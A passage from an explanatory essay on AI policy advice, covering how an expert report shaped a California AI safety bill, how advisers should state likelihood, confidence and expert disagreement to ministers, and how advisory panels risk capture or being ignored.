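The report probably shaped the bill, given the order of events and Wiener's own explanation. The resemblance between the report and the law doesn't prove this, because Wiener wanted an AI safety law before the experts met, and several large developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks. The report also gave Newsom a reason to sign an AI safety bill a year after refusing to sign one.

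The experts had advantages that the UN panel lacks. The man who asked for their advice could sign or veto the resulting bill, they finished while the legislature was still working on it, and their recommendations were close enough to legal rules for a senator to adapt them in weeks. The UN panel gives its report to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that has no power to make rules.

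### How to write that you are not sure

A body that is good at all this can still mislead a minister with one careless word. Readers disagree widely about what "likely" means, so some organisations give such words fixed meanings, though not all of them use the same ones. The table applies the IPCC's scale and British intelligence analysts' scale to the same five estimates.

| Estimate | IPCC | British intelligence |
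|---|---|---|
| 15% | Unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 45% | About as likely as not | Realistic possibility |
| 70% | Likely | Likely |
| 85% | Likely | Highly likely |

The safest practice is to print the number next to the word every time, because a minister who reads only the first page won't see a glossary on page 90.

Advisers also have to separate likelihood from *confidence*, which describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree about it. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on a hospital at 20 per cent, based on ten years of records from similar hospitals. She also puts the chance of a new kind of attack by AI agents at 20 per cent, but that figure is her experts' guess. A single new study could move the second estimate to 5 or 50 per cent but would hardly change the first, so the minister has more reason to pay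 for research on the second. If the adviser had written only "moderate risk" for both, the minister couldn't have known that the evidence for the second was weaker.

Advice to ministers should state experts' disagreements in a separate sentence. Suppose ten experts put the chance of a disaster at 1, 2, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 per cent. The strongest statement that all ten accept is that the chance is at least 1 per cent, which is almost no help to a minister whose threshold for acting is 10 per cent. The UN panel's July report has this weakness. The panel says its members broadly agree and that nobody has to endorse every point, but it doesn't show who disagreed about what. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's mandate includes recording disagreements. Ressa's "floor" is a fair description of such a report, but a minister deciding how much to spend on protection also needs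 to know how high the serious estimates go.

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies produced a secret assessment of Iraq's weapons. It included a dissent by the State Department's analysts, who did not find a convincing case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The public version left out this dissent, which turned out to be right.

Here is the kind of sentence that often appears in briefings on AI:

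> Experts warn that AI could soon make it significantly easier to create biological weapons, although the evidence remains mixed.

Hardly anything could prove this wrong. "Could" fits a chance of 1 per cent or 90, "soon" has no date, "significantly" has no size, and "mixed" doesn't tell the reader which evidence points which way. For the health minister who is considering compulsory safety tests, an adviser with a panel of nine experts (their estimates here are invented) could write:

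> It is unlikely (about a 20 per cent chance) that by July 2030 a publicly available AI model will raise beginners' success rate by 20 percentage points or more on a harmless task that stands in for weapons work. We have low confidence in this estimate because the only large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. Seven of our nine experts put the chance between 10 and 30 per cent. The other two put it above 50 per cent because newer models no longer make some of the mistakes that held beginners back. A trial of current models could change our view. This assessment uses evidence available up to December 2026.

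This version is more than five times as long, but the minister can act on it. She had decided to support the tests if the chance was above 10 per cent, and the event described as "unlikely" meets that condition. If the adviser had sent only the word, the minister might have dropped the law.

### How good advice goes to waste

People keep citing reports after the findings are out of date. By May 2027, when the UN panel's next yearly report is due, the figures in its July report will be a year old. Authors could give each finding an expiry date. A figure for the best model's cyber skills might stay accurate for three months, while a finding about how schools adopt new tools could stay accurate for several years.

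*Capture* happens when the people a body is supposed to assess, or those who pay for it, gain influence over its conclusions. Oweke counted four members of the UN panel whose main job is at a large American technology company. The panel also takes money from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which has its roots in a technology fortune. Tucker and colleagues found no published amounts or conditions for this funding, and no declarations of interest by individual members. They stressed that the missing information is not evidence of capture, but without it readers can't rule capture out.

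Tucker and colleagues suggest publishing each member's interests, as the European Medicines Agency does in a searchable database, and setting up a committee that can make members step aside. They also want donors to pay into a common fund, so that no government can link its money to a particular report. A simpler check, which readers can do themselves, is to see whether people without a member's interests make the same point. In September, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind was among the members who criticised fearful language about AI, and her employer benefits if the public is calm. But Ressa and Bengio, who don't work for an AI company, made much the same point, so her job is a poor reason to dismiss it.

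Much advice goes to waste because nobody planned to use it. At other times, a government has to decide before any advisory body has finished. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted the order 18 days later. Tucker and colleagues criticise both steps because they were left to executive discretion, with no process set by law. The UN panel was finishing its report that month and could not have helped. For decisions like this, a government needs a few advisers who already know the models and can answer within days, such as the staff of a testing institute.

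For slower decisions, it would help to require governments to respond to advice. Britain's Climate Change Act requires the government to answer its climate advisers' yearly progress report in parliament by a fixed date. A similar rule for AI could give ministers 60 days to accept, reject or postpone each main finding of a testing institute, with reasons. Ministers could still reply vaguely, so the institute should publish its assessment of their answers. Before starting a report, the institute should also ask the ministry which decision the report is for, who will make that decision and when. If nobody there knows, the institute's staff would probably do more good by testing another model.
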